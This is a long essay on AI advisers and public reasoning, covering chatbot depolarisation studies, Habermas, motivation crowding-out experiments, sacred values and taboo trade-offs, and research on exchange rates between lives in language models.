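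Williams gives a commercial reason and a social one. AI companies compete to sell expert-level intelligence, and a product that spreads falsehoods carries legal and reputational risks. Chatbots can also keep answering questions indefinitely, and they can correct people without the condescension that makes human experts annoying. Hvylya reports that Williams expects an effect "at the margin" and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the information they get.

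Later that month, Burn-Murdoch tried to test the idea for the Financial Times in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of answers about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had language models play users discussing political subjects with the leading chatbots. Grok nudged the simulated users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. On average, all four moved users at the extremes towards the middle, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics.

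James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). No one changed their mind in these tests. Burn-Murdoch estimated where a user would end up by averaging the user's first position, weighted at 80%, with the chatbot's answer, weighted at 20%. He justified this by citing a study in Science on AI persuasion, but Rosen-Birch points out that the study's chatbots were instructed to persuade people, and that it doesn't support a general 20% shift.

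The averaging is a serious problem because a weighted average always falls between its two starting points, so any chatbot milder than the user will appear to moderate the user. If a user is at 10 on some scale of extremity and a chatbot is at 4, the formula moves the user to 8.8. The tests may give some evidence of where the chatbots stand, but the formula guarantees that people move towards them and fixes how far.

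*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, disputes the scale as well, saying that its far-left end was essentially Barack Obama's position. The blogger also objects to treating "expert" and "moderate" as the same thing. News media that gave lobbyists equal time on climate change in the name of balance moved away from the experts, and some fringe views later turn out to be right.

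There is better evidence that chatbots can bring real people closer together. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two preregistered experiments with representative American samples, on the Ukraine war and immigration policy. In the first, AI reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. But the AI was being used specifically to reduce polarization, and ordinary conversations may do much less, as the eight-week experiment with covert persuasion suggests. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen, in *Researchers* (2026), also found that all the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask how to vote. Expert consensus can't settle that question, so chatbots aren't simply repeating it.

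Even if Williams is right, he describes only a change in people's conclusions. Suppose a man believes that immigrants have halved wages in his town, and a chatbot shows him that they haven't. He has moved towards expert opinion on a question that experts can answer, and he's better off for it. But how many people his country should admit also depends on fairness and what citizens owe to strangers, so a chatbot that answers that question with wage statistics alone has depoliticized it. If both conversations leave the man at the same point on a left–right scale, the scale can't distinguish them. Researchers would have to ask people before and after the conversation whether experts, voters or each family should decide the matter, which would show whether it had moved in Hay's table.

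### Whether an AI system can take part in the conversation

In his later work, Habermas worried about everyday life as well as government. He used "lifeworld" for the shared understandings that people rely on and renew by talking to each other. Carrigan (2022), in *Habermas on colonisation of the lifeworld*, quotes Habermas's comparison of the demands of economic and administrative systems to colonial masters arriving in a tribal society. For example, a brother and sister who used to argue about who should look after their mother might now just check what the eligibility form allows.

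Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026), in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, extend this to chatbots. They use Habermas's distinction between instrumental action, which uses something or someone to get a result, and communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding. A chatbot, they argue, is a "stochastic parrot" that produces probable sentences without understanding them. They consider it unreliable and therefore insincere, so people can only use it instrumentally. But because it feels like a conversation partner, in their view, people spend more time on imitation dialogue, get worse at real dialogue, and have less room for the discussion democracy depends on. They want to confine chatbots to clearly limited instrumental tasks.

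The claim that conversations with AI can only be instrumental assumes that the systems understand nothing, which looks weak. The parrot comparison dates from 2021. Even the small models that Liga's team tested could usually tell a moral phrase from one about etiquette, and today's assistants can follow a long argument and find the step where it fails. Philosophers may still deny that this is full understanding, but it is much more than repeating likely sentences. It is also doubtful that being unreliable makes a system insincere, since a forgetful friend can be both unreliable and sincere.

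Other parts of the critique don't depend on the premise. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, shares some of the doubts about what chatbots grasp, but puts more weight on their relations with people. In Habermas's theory, someone who says "you ought to visit her" makes a claim about what is right between people who share a social world, and must be ready to defend it to them as an equal. A chatbot isn't part of that world, because however well it understands the daughter's situation, it won't take a turn sitting with her mother or pay the tax if the public decides to fund home care. Monti also worries that chatbots could gradually change the words people use to work out what they want, for ends those people didn't help choose. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, accepts the parrot comparison but also argues, without relying on it, that every AI application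 contains value judgments made by some person or company, so describing one as neutral hides a political choice.

The claim about lost conversation does not depend on the premise either, because an assistant that understood everything could take up even more of people's time. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether people who consult an assistant about a family decision go on to discuss it less with their families. They might instead discuss it more. The daughter, for example, might practise what she wants to say to her brother with the assistant, and then ring him.

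## How prices and cost-benefit language can weaken moral motives

If the brother abroad offered to pay his sister for every evening she spends with their mother, she might start to see the visits as a badly paid job and go less often, even though the money gives her another reason to go. Economists call this crowding out, the weakening of a moral or civic motive when someone introduces a price, fine or payment. An adviser who answers the care-home question in terms of fees doesn't pay the daughter anything, so research on crowding out applies to advice only if talking about money can have a similar effect by itself.

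### When paying people backfires

In a simple model, a person does something if her moral motive (m) plus any payment (p) is greater than the cost to her (c):

m + p > c

Suppose a woman values helping strangers by giving blood at $12, and would need $10 to make up for the time and discomfort. She donates unpaid. Then a clinic offers her $2, which makes the donation feel less like a gift and halves the value she places on it to $6. Since 6 + 2 is less than 10, she stays at home. The clinic would have to pay her more than $4 for her to donate again.

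The table applies this to five people whose motives are worth $4, $8, $11, $12 and $14.

| Payment | Donors if payment leaves motives alone | Donors if any payment halves motives |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3 | 3 |
| $2 | 3 | 0 |
| $5 | 4 | 3 |
| $7 | 5 | 4 |
| $9 | 5 | 5 |

Small payments do the most harm here because people lose half their motive and get little money in return. If the clinic pays donors $5 each, it spends $15 on three donors who used to give for free.

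Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, give a general version for effort that can vary by degrees. If P is a person's effort and E is the size of the reward or penalty, then

dP/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is positive because each extra bit of effort costs more and brings less benefit than the one before. C_PE, the effect of the reward on the cost of extra effort, is normally negative, which pushes effort up. B_PE is the effect of the reward on the benefit a person gets from extra effort, including the satisfaction of doing it. In standard economics, B_PE is zero. If B_PE is negative and larger in size than C_PE, paying people makes them do less.

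Rewards and rules can also strengthen a motive, which economists call crowding in (a positive B_PE). Frey and Jegen expect this when people feel supported, and expect the motive to weaken when people feel controlled. They mention a patient who kept neglecting to take her blood-pressure pills despite her doctor's warnings, but took them after a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her.

Psychologists have tested the idea in many laboratory experiments and disagreed about the results. Cameron, Pierce and Eisenberger concluded in the 1990s that crowding out was largely a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 that this analysis had dropped nearly a fifth of the relevant studies as outliers and had included boring tasks, which people had no interest in to begin with. In their own analysis of 68 experiments, rewards such as money reliably reduced people's interest in tasks they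 had enjoyed. But enjoying a task is different from feeling a duty to do it, so the studies of blood donation, nuclear waste and day care are more relevant to moral motives.

### Blood, nuclear waste and late parents

The British social scientist Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would undermine the wish to give it. Frey and Jegen, who agree that payment can crowd out moral motives, admit that he had no serious evidence for this. The economists Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested his claim in a 2008 Swedish study, which asked 262 people to take a health check so they could become blood donors. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. Offering 50 kronor (about $7) reduced this to 30%, and adding the option of giving the money to charity brought it back to 53%. The offer had no clear effect on men.

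Trials with real donations mostly contradict Titmuss's general prediction that rewards drive donors away. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim offered gift cards worth $5 to $15 at American Red Cross blood drives, and more people came as the value rose, though some would otherwise have donated at a drive nearby. In a 2013 review, they reported that 18 of 19 rewards tested in the field had increased donations. In a meta-analysis that year, Niza, Tung and Marteau found no reliable effect in either direction. Many people in the field trials had given blood before, and a gift card may feel more like a thank-you than a wage, but Titmuss's general prediction still looks wrong.

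The best-known evidence for crowding out in politics comes from Switzerland. In spring 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 people whether they would accept a nuclear-waste repository in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When the researchers asked the same people to suppose that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, support fell to 24.6%. The offers ranged from 2,500 to 7,500 francs per person a year, in a region where the median household earned 5,250 francs a month. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also reports a second survey of 206 residents, in which support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

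Tripling the offer made no significant difference. This doesn't fit well with the simple model in which an offer destroys civic motives but people still want money, because a larger offer should then win some of them back. One possible reason is that the money was hypothetical. Someone who has just said yes out of duty can refuse it to show that she can't be bought, without giving up any real money. She might answer differently if the offer were real.

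More recent Swiss opinion doesn't suggest a general aversion to compensation. In an autumn 2023 survey reported in *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* by Nagra, the organisation planning the repository, 68% of people in the proposed region said they would accept it. According to The Swiss Times' *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH* (2024), 71% thought financial compensation for the region was fine if it wasn't excessive. But these figures don't show how a specific offer would change anyone's answer.

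*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) recorded how often parents came late to ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where they had to collect their children by four o'clock. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for coming more than ten minutes late. They dropped it twelve weeks later. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

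| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the waiting teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. The fine made her time look like something they could buy. After the fine was removed, parents still treated her time as a commodity, but one that was now free. In the model in Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst's *The Price of a Price* (2004), removing a payment also may not restore the old norm if people care about social approval.

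But Gneezy and Rustichini offer a second explanation that doesn't involve morality. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would expel their child if they were late too often. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still believed this after the fine ended. The researchers couldn't rule out either explanation.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the earlier study, recording each family separately, and reported similar results. Lateness increased most among families who had often been late before the fine. These parents had apparently already felt less restrained by the teacher's kindness, so the result counts slightly against the moral explanation.

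Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, asked people online how they would behave in a similar situation. People expected to be late less when there was a fine, and their moral concerns about lateness didn't shift in the way Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation predicts. People may not foresee how a fine will change their habits, so I would give the field studies more weight on behaviour. The evidence on why people behave as they do is weak on both sides.

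### A changed motive or a changed reading

Even if the fine did have a moral effect, it could have worked in two ways. It could have changed parents' motives, so that they cared less about keeping a teacher waiting. Or parents might still have thought it wrong to exploit someone's kindness, but seen the situation differently, believing that they were now buying a service and therefore not exploiting anyone.

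How easily the damage from a fine can be undone depends on why parents began arriving late more often. At the Haifa daycares, the fines went to the owner, and the teachers who stayed late got nothing. Parents who had assumed the fines compensated the teachers might have become punctual again on learning this, but parents who had stopped caring about the teachers would not. The researchers didn't test this by telling parents where the money went.

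*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) tested the second possibility more directly. Participants imagined being managers in an industry whose firms had agreed to limit pollution. In two studies, people cooperated less under a weak system of inspections and fines than under no system. The second study suggested that sanctions affected whether people thought they were making an ethical decision or a business one.

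A manager who sees the decision as ethical asks whether it is right to break the agreement, while one who sees it as a business decision compares costs. If running the filters costs $50,000, the fine is $200,000 and the chance of an inspection is 10%, the expected fine is $20,000, so polluting is cheaper. A much larger fine would make running the filters cheaper, which explains why weak sanctions in particular do harm.

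In *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, Weber, Kopelman and Messick place this in a broader theory, suggesting that people facing a choice ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" On this view, a woman whose values stay the same can bargain hard over a used car and refuse to bargain with her sister. An adviser could influence her answer just by telling her what kind of situation she is in.

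### Do markets make people less moral?

Some economists have claimed that markets weaken morality even when the amount of money stays the same. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech let people in Germany choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers carried out the choices. When people decided alone, 46% took €10 and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide €20, knowing that any deal would kill a mouse, and 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm* reports that the figure was 76% in a market with more traders. It also quotes Falk and Szech's suggestion that markets may divert attention from the moral implications of trading.

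The economist Bart Wilson objected, in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), that Falk and Szech treated gassing a mouse for money as a moral lapse but gassing one for science as permissible. A more damaging problem is that people who decided alone chose once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted each seller's lowest price across the rounds, so a seller had ten chances to lapse.

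Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of bargaining and repetition. Their participants in Zurich could take money for themselves or let the researchers donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some bargained and some decided alone, for either one round or ten. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

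| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

Comparing the top left with the bottom right reproduces the original result. But when the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference. Many people who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once, perhaps because they felt that a generous choice in one round excused a selfish one in another.

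The correction removes the best-known evidence that markets corrupt people, though Bartling and colleagues stress that markets might still corrupt them in other settings. Everyone in both experiments could get money for making a harmful choice, including those who decided alone. The experiments compare two ways of getting that money, so they can't show what happens when someone puts a price on a choice that previously had none.

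Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people among 45 of the designs. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations, but the true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three in ten designs. A single experiment, such as the one with the mice, is therefore a poor guide to markets in general.

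### Talking about costs without paying anyone

Other experiments have changed only the description of a choice. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play a game for money in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. With the same payoffs, about two-thirds cooperated when the researchers called it the Community Game, and about one-third when they called it the Wall Street Game.

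This shows that a commercial label alone can change behaviour, though perhaps not by changing anyone's morals. Someone playing the Wall Street Game may expect the other player to be selfish. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found in 2012 that the effect of such labels disappeared when players moved in turn and the second player could see the first player's move, which supports this explanation. The daughter isn't playing against her mother, so an answer about fees may affect her less than the label affected the students.

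Maryam Kouchaki and colleagues reported in 2013 that seeing words or pictures related to money led people to think in business terms and behave less ethically. If so, an adviser could make people behave less ethically just by mentioning a price. However, large attempts to replicate other effects of brief reminders of money have mostly failed, so this result may not be reliable.

An adviser's answer is longer and more relevant to the person's choice than a passing reminder. It is more like the cost messages about surveillance and hiring algorithms, which lowered moral conviction without any payment. But those experiments didn't test whether readers then behaved less morally. *Markets and Morality* reports that workers on individual-based pay became more willing to sacrifice one person to save five in trolley dilemmas, but these workers were earning real money.

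No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who get advice only about costs neglect a duty they would otherwise have met. I think the effect is likely for people who haven't yet considered the duty.

### The ethical case for and against counting costs

Cost-benefit analysis estimates a decision's gains and losses for everyone in money. The decision passes if the gains exceed the losses. Safety from death isn't sold directly, so economists look at what people would pay to reduce a risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. When the deaths lie in the future, the result of the analysis also depends on the discount rate.

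The political scientist Steven Kelman criticized cost-benefit analysis in a 1981 article, "Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique". His first premise is that an act can be wrong even if its benefits exceed its costs, because people have rights and duties that don't depend on the total. For example, it would be wrong for a town to silence an annoying speaker just because the neighbours would pay more for quiet than he would pay to speak. His second premise is that money is a bad measure of things people don't normally buy, since what someone would pay as a shopper may differ from what she would support as a citizen. His third is that putting a price on something can itself make people value it less. Kelman concludes that governments shouldn't use cost-benefit analysis to decide what is right in matters such as health and the environment, or spend heavily on producing the figures it requires.

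The first premise is true, but it supports only part of the conclusion. A government can rule out anything that violates people's rights and then compare the costs of the remaining options. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reviewed regulations for the Obama administration, adds that refusing to count costs and benefits can lead to more deaths. Suppose an official has $100 million to spend on either road barriers that would save 50 people or water filters that would save 5. If she finds such comparisons distasteful and picks the filters, 45 more people die. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration has declined to require separate child seats for babies on planes, because having to buy an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous.

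These examples compare lives with lives, so they don't require anyone to price a life in dollars. But a government deciding whether to spend $100 million on safety or on schools does have to price lives, at least implicitly. Kelman's doubts about the figures are strongest for this kind of decision, though the government must still choose even if it doesn't use them.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson starts from the premise that people value things in different ways, as when they use tools, love their children and respect strangers. She also assumes that willingness to pay is a suitable measure for things we value only for their use. Anderson denies that market choices reveal how much people value their lives. A miner may take a dangerous job because he has to feed his family, and his extra pay then reflects his duties and lack of alternatives more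 than how much he values his life. She concludes that citizens should settle questions about safety and nature through discussion rather than by adding up what each would pay.

Sunstein replies that the figures put a price on small reductions in risk, not on anyone's life. If people would pay $100 to avoid a risk, a regulation that makes them pay $500 forces them to buy protection they think isn't worth the money. This argument is good when the people at risk pay the bill and understand the danger, but it fails when a factory's owners save the money and its neighbours breathe the smoke. Poor neighbours might offer little for clean air because they have little money, which doesn't make it fair to poison them. The miner's case is a serious problem for estimates based on wages, though economists can also ask people about risks directly.

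In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel objects to markets in certain goods on two grounds. The first is fairness, since a desperate person who sells a kidney may not have chosen freely. The second is corruption. Sandel argues that some goods depend on attitudes such as gratitude, civic duty or respect, and that buying and selling these goods expresses and encourages a different attitude, which crowds out the right one. He cites the Swiss survey and the Haifa fines as evidence, and concludes that the public should debate what a good means before letting a market in it develop.

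Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply in *Markets Without Limits* (2016) that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. They argue that the meaning of a payment is a social convention, since cash is an insulting gift in some cultures but a respectful one in others. They think people should change a convention against selling kidneys if it leaves patients to die. They also deny that markets must corrupt the people who use them, and the blood trials and the Zurich experiment support them on this. The Haifa studies show that a badly designed payment can backfire, but that is a reason to test payments case by case rather than assume they all corrupt.

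Brennan and Jaworski's principle defends paying for things that are already permissible without payment. It would allow paying a carer to sit with the mother, since anyone may sit with her for free. But to apply the principle, someone first has to ask whether an act would be wrong without money.

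## Sacred values and whether an adviser should present them as tradable

The daughter might readily compare the fees of three care homes. If an adviser then asked how much money would make up for breaking a promise to her mother, the question itself might offend her. Psychologists would call the promise a sacred value, one she won't exchange for money or other ordinary goods. An adviser who asks her to weigh it against the price of the flat treats it as tradable.

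### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance". This describes what people profess, which may differ from how they act. A man can call life priceless and still put off replacing his worn brakes to save money.

A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, such as money for a house. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a vote for cash. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, as when a hospital has one liver and two dying children who need it.

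In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock explain the taboo by distinguishing four kinds of relationship, each with its own rules: families share, soldiers obey officers, citizens get one vote each, and customers pay. A trade becomes taboo when someone applies the customer's rules to one of the other three. This is why people asked to put a price on their children or their friendships find the question offensive as well as hard to answer.

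Which deals people consider taboo depends partly on their politics. In the early 1990s, Tetlock and colleagues asked American student activists about deals such as buying a house, an organ or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo deals, socialists disliked even many of the routine ones, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying doctors and lawyers. There were only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, but the differences were large. An adviser therefore can't work from a fixed list of sacred values, because a question that seems ordinary to one user may insult another.

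### The administrator who hesitated

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages care at a hospital. In one version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny, or on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the other, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and a six-year-old boy. Some readers were told that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others were told that he found it very difficult and thought for a long time. The table shows readers' average outrage at Robert on a scale from 1 to 7.

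| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look better when he was choosing between two children and worse when he was choosing between a child and money. In the money version, his decision affected readers' outrage more than his hesitation did. Outrage averaged 5.41 if he let Johnny die and 2.45 if he saved him. But even when he saved Johnny, it averaged 3.43 if he had thought for a long time and 1.51 if he hadn't. Readers seem to have blamed him for considering the money at all. By the same logic, an assistant that lists the pros and cons of a taboo trade could offend a user even if it agrees with her in the end.

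The experiment varied difficulty and time together, so it can't show which one readers objected to. The story also never mentions the other patients whom better equipment and doctors would presumably save. If it had included a girl who would die without a new scanner, the same $1 million decision would have looked tragic. Whether a trade looks taboo can therefore depend on whom the speaker mentions. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade they would otherwise reject with outrage once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

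### Money and symbolic concessions in peace deals

Whereas those participants judged an imaginary hospital, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people about a conflict they were living through in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. The respondents were 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about, but only some held the issue as a sacred value, meaning they rejected any compromise however much their people would gain. About 46% of the settlers held this view about giving up land, and over 80% of the refugees held it about their right to return to their former homes.

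Each person responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set for settlers, the basic deal required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, a mostly symbolic concession because the basic deal already said that Israel wouldn't absorb any refugees.

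The extra money made people who merely had a strong preference less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made people with a sacred value angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on people with a sacred value, cutting the odds of strong support for violence by about three-quarters among settlers and roughly halving the odds of intense anger among students. It didn't make people more confident that the deal would bring peace, so better prospects for peace probably don't fully explain the effect.

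Some versions of the deals offered a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, and this also hardened opposition among people with sacred values. Freedom from violence saves lives, so an adviser can't assume that pointing to the lives at stake will always turn a taboo trade into a tragic one that people are willing to discuss. Opposition softened when the other side took a loss over something it held sacred. The deals were hypothetical, but a Hamas spokesman took a similar position in 2006, telling the researchers that Israel should first apologize for 1948 "and then we can talk".

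### How far sacred values bend

Other psychologists doubt that these values are as absolute as people claim. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called them protected values in 1997. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote a definition of them as values that "resist trade-offs with other values, particularly with economic values". In surveys, people who held such a value often said that destroying a small forest was as bad as destroying a large one.

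In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as felling an old forest or buying clothes made by children. The students called 57% of the acts unacceptable no matter how great the benefit. When an interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would justify each of these acts, they could do so about half the time, but they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

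Small probabilities had more effect. In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for instance, wipe out a wild plant. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain.

| | Harm has a 1 in 10 million chance | Harm has a 1 in 10 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where they had said any harm was unacceptable | 43% | 8% |
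| Other cases | 86% | 34% |

In a further experiment, people were also more willing to accept a few instances of harm than many, though the number shouldn't matter to someone who rejects the harm absolutely. Rounding one in ten million down to zero might explain the earlier result, but not this one. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits the wheat case better than the interviews, in which people kept nine in ten of their absolute answers.

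Accepting a small risk to something doesn't show that a person would trade it away. A woman who crosses a busy road to collect $1,000 accepts a tiny risk of death, but she hasn't agreed to die for some larger sum. Baron and Leshner have a good reply for governments. An agency that repeatedly takes a 10% risk of losing a species will lose about ten species in a hundred decisions, so it can't accept the risk as a policy and reject the loss.

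Large benefits also change some minds. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 Americans about systems for paying kidney donors. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many transplants it would bring, but about 18% would switch to supporting it if the number of transplants rose enough. Respondents especially disliked systems in which patients pay donors directly, which they considered unfair. So people who object to "selling kidneys" may object mainly to rich patients outbidding poor ones, and an adviser who asks only whether kidneys should have a price would not learn this.

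### Arguments for presenting the trade

The main argument for presenting sacred values as tradable is that scarce resources force a trade anyway. A hospital that spends $1 million on one patient can't spend it on another, whether or not anyone compares the two. Baron and Leshner add that absolute values make collective decisions impossible. If three citizens would each pay $20 in tax to save a forest and a fourth gives it infinite value, the average is infinite regardless of the other three answers.

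This holds for money, organs and hospital beds, but not for the many sacred values that only rule out certain acts. A country can refuse to let people sell their votes and also refuse to torture prisoners, since neither refusal makes the other harder. Scarcity also doesn't fix the size of a budget. When Baron and Leshner asked people to choose between cuts to two programmes they had called protected, they answered in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided. That is wishful thinking if the budget is fixed, but legislatures set budgets and can change them.

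A second argument is that hiding a trade-off harms the people left out of the description. Readers want Robert to save Johnny because the story includes Johnny's name and age but omits the patients who need the scanner. This argument is sound, and it gives an adviser a strong reason to mention the people on the other side of a trade-off. It doesn't justify putting a dollar figure on anyone, because an adviser can describe those people without one.

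### Arguments against it

Critics object first that presenting sacred values as tradable insults people, and the hospital and peace-deal experiments show that it can. But the offence often comes from the unit or the terms of payment. *What's bad is easy* notes that people typically treat a trade as taboo when asked to express a value such as freedom in an unfamiliar measure such as dollars. An adviser can often compare lives with lives instead. A decision-maker may need to hear the comparison even if it still offends her.

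The second objection is that pricing some things destroys them. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend, so anyone who names a price has already damaged the friendship. Tetlock and colleagues put it as "To compare is to destroy." In their own data, however, briefly considering the taboo deals seems to have made students defend the value harder. Liberal and conservative students who had just considered the deals were more eager to campaign against the sale of adoption rights than those who had not, at about 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.4. Months of advice in terms of prices might still weaken their commitment. Raz's point also depends on a person's role, since a health official who refuses to compare treatments is failing at the job, even though a father should not put a price on his daughter.

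Critics also say that trading presumes a single scale of value. Baron and Leshner quote Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that cost-benefit analysis ignores the difference between higher and lower goods. She is right about an analysis that converts everything into dollars. But people can choose between goods without a common unit. A man can skip a concert to sit with a sick friend without knowing how many concerts the friend is worth. If he makes hundreds of such choices, an economist could calculate an exchange rate from them, but that rate would summarize his decisions, and he needn't have used it to make any of them.

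### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a regional health official has $10 million left and asks an assistant how to spend it. She could buy a drug for 20 children with a rare, fatal disease, or vaccinate 200,000 people against a common infection that mostly kills older people. The figures below are invented and assume that each child saved would gain 60 years of life and each older person 12.

| | Drug for 20 children | Vaccine for 200,000 people |
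|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Deaths prevented | 16 | 40 |
| Cost per death prevented | $625,000 | $250,000 |
| Years of life gained | 960 | 480 |
| Cost per year of life gained | $10,400 | $20,800 |

An assistant could recommend the vaccine in three ways. The taboo version would be, "Saving one of these children costs $625,000, which is more than a child's life is worth to the health service. Spend the money on vaccination."

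An adviser that treats the choice as a routine trade-off might answer, "Vaccination prevents a death for $250,000, and the drug prevents one for $625,000. Vaccination is more cost-effective, so fund that."

A tragic version would be, "Whichever programme you choose, people will die whom the other would have saved. The vaccine would save about 40 people, most of them old. The drug would save about 16 children, who would gain more years of life in total. I lean towards the vaccine because more people would live, but someone who gives more weight to years could reasonably choose the drug. Before deciding, I would ask whether the manufacturer will lower its price and whether the budget can grow. If neither is possible, I would tell the families the real reason."

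The taboo answer is offensive and misdescribes the choice. The official is weighing children against the 40 other people the money would save, not against the money itself. An assistant could make the reverse mistake by replying that no budget can justify letting a child die. It would then be choosing the drug without mentioning the 40 people, even though its reply sounds like respect for a sacred value.

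The arithmetic in the routine answer is correct, and the answer offends almost nobody. However, it is based on deaths, and the same calculation in years of life would favour the drug. Choosing the measure involves a moral judgment, as choosing the discount rate does, and an official who sees only the cost per death has no reason to notice that judgment.

The tragic answer is the best of the three because it is the most accurate, as long as the budget is fixed. If the health service had $30 million in reserve, the same solemn language would make avoidable deaths sound inevitable. Tetlock's work on reframing suggests that people might well accept that framing, so the assistant should check that the budget is fixed before it describes the choice as tragic.

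The right answer also depends on who is asking. If the mother of one of the 20 children wants help with a letter to the official, the assistant can help her argue for the drug without asking her to weigh her child against 40 strangers. It shouldn't misstate the facts about the vaccine.

### Exchange rates between lives in language models

If language models already valued some people's lives above others', their advice on such a budget might reflect it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and the models had to pick one. From these choices the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that predicts which outcome the model will pick. For lives saved in each country, they then fitted a curve:

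U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people saved, and a and b can differ between countries. Outcomes with equal utility are worth the same to the model. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, saving ten Americans has about the same utility as saving one Japanese person. This is roughly the rate that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They call such results deeply ingrained biases, and note that the model's answers to direct questions may contradict them.

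*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o compared saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, across 11 countries. When it had to favour one side, it again ranked some countries above others. When it could also answer "No preference", it did so every time. A person forced to pick between two strangers might pick one out of habit, without thinking that stranger's life is worth ten times as much, and the same could be true of a model. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o treats everyone equally. It may have learned to say that all lives count the same and still favour some people when the comparison is less obvious.

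The wording causes a further problem, because both studies presented the outcomes as observations about the world. News that doctors have saved a Norwegian from cholera also implies that cholera has reached Norway, so a model could prefer to hear about a rescue somewhere else without valuing Norwegians less.

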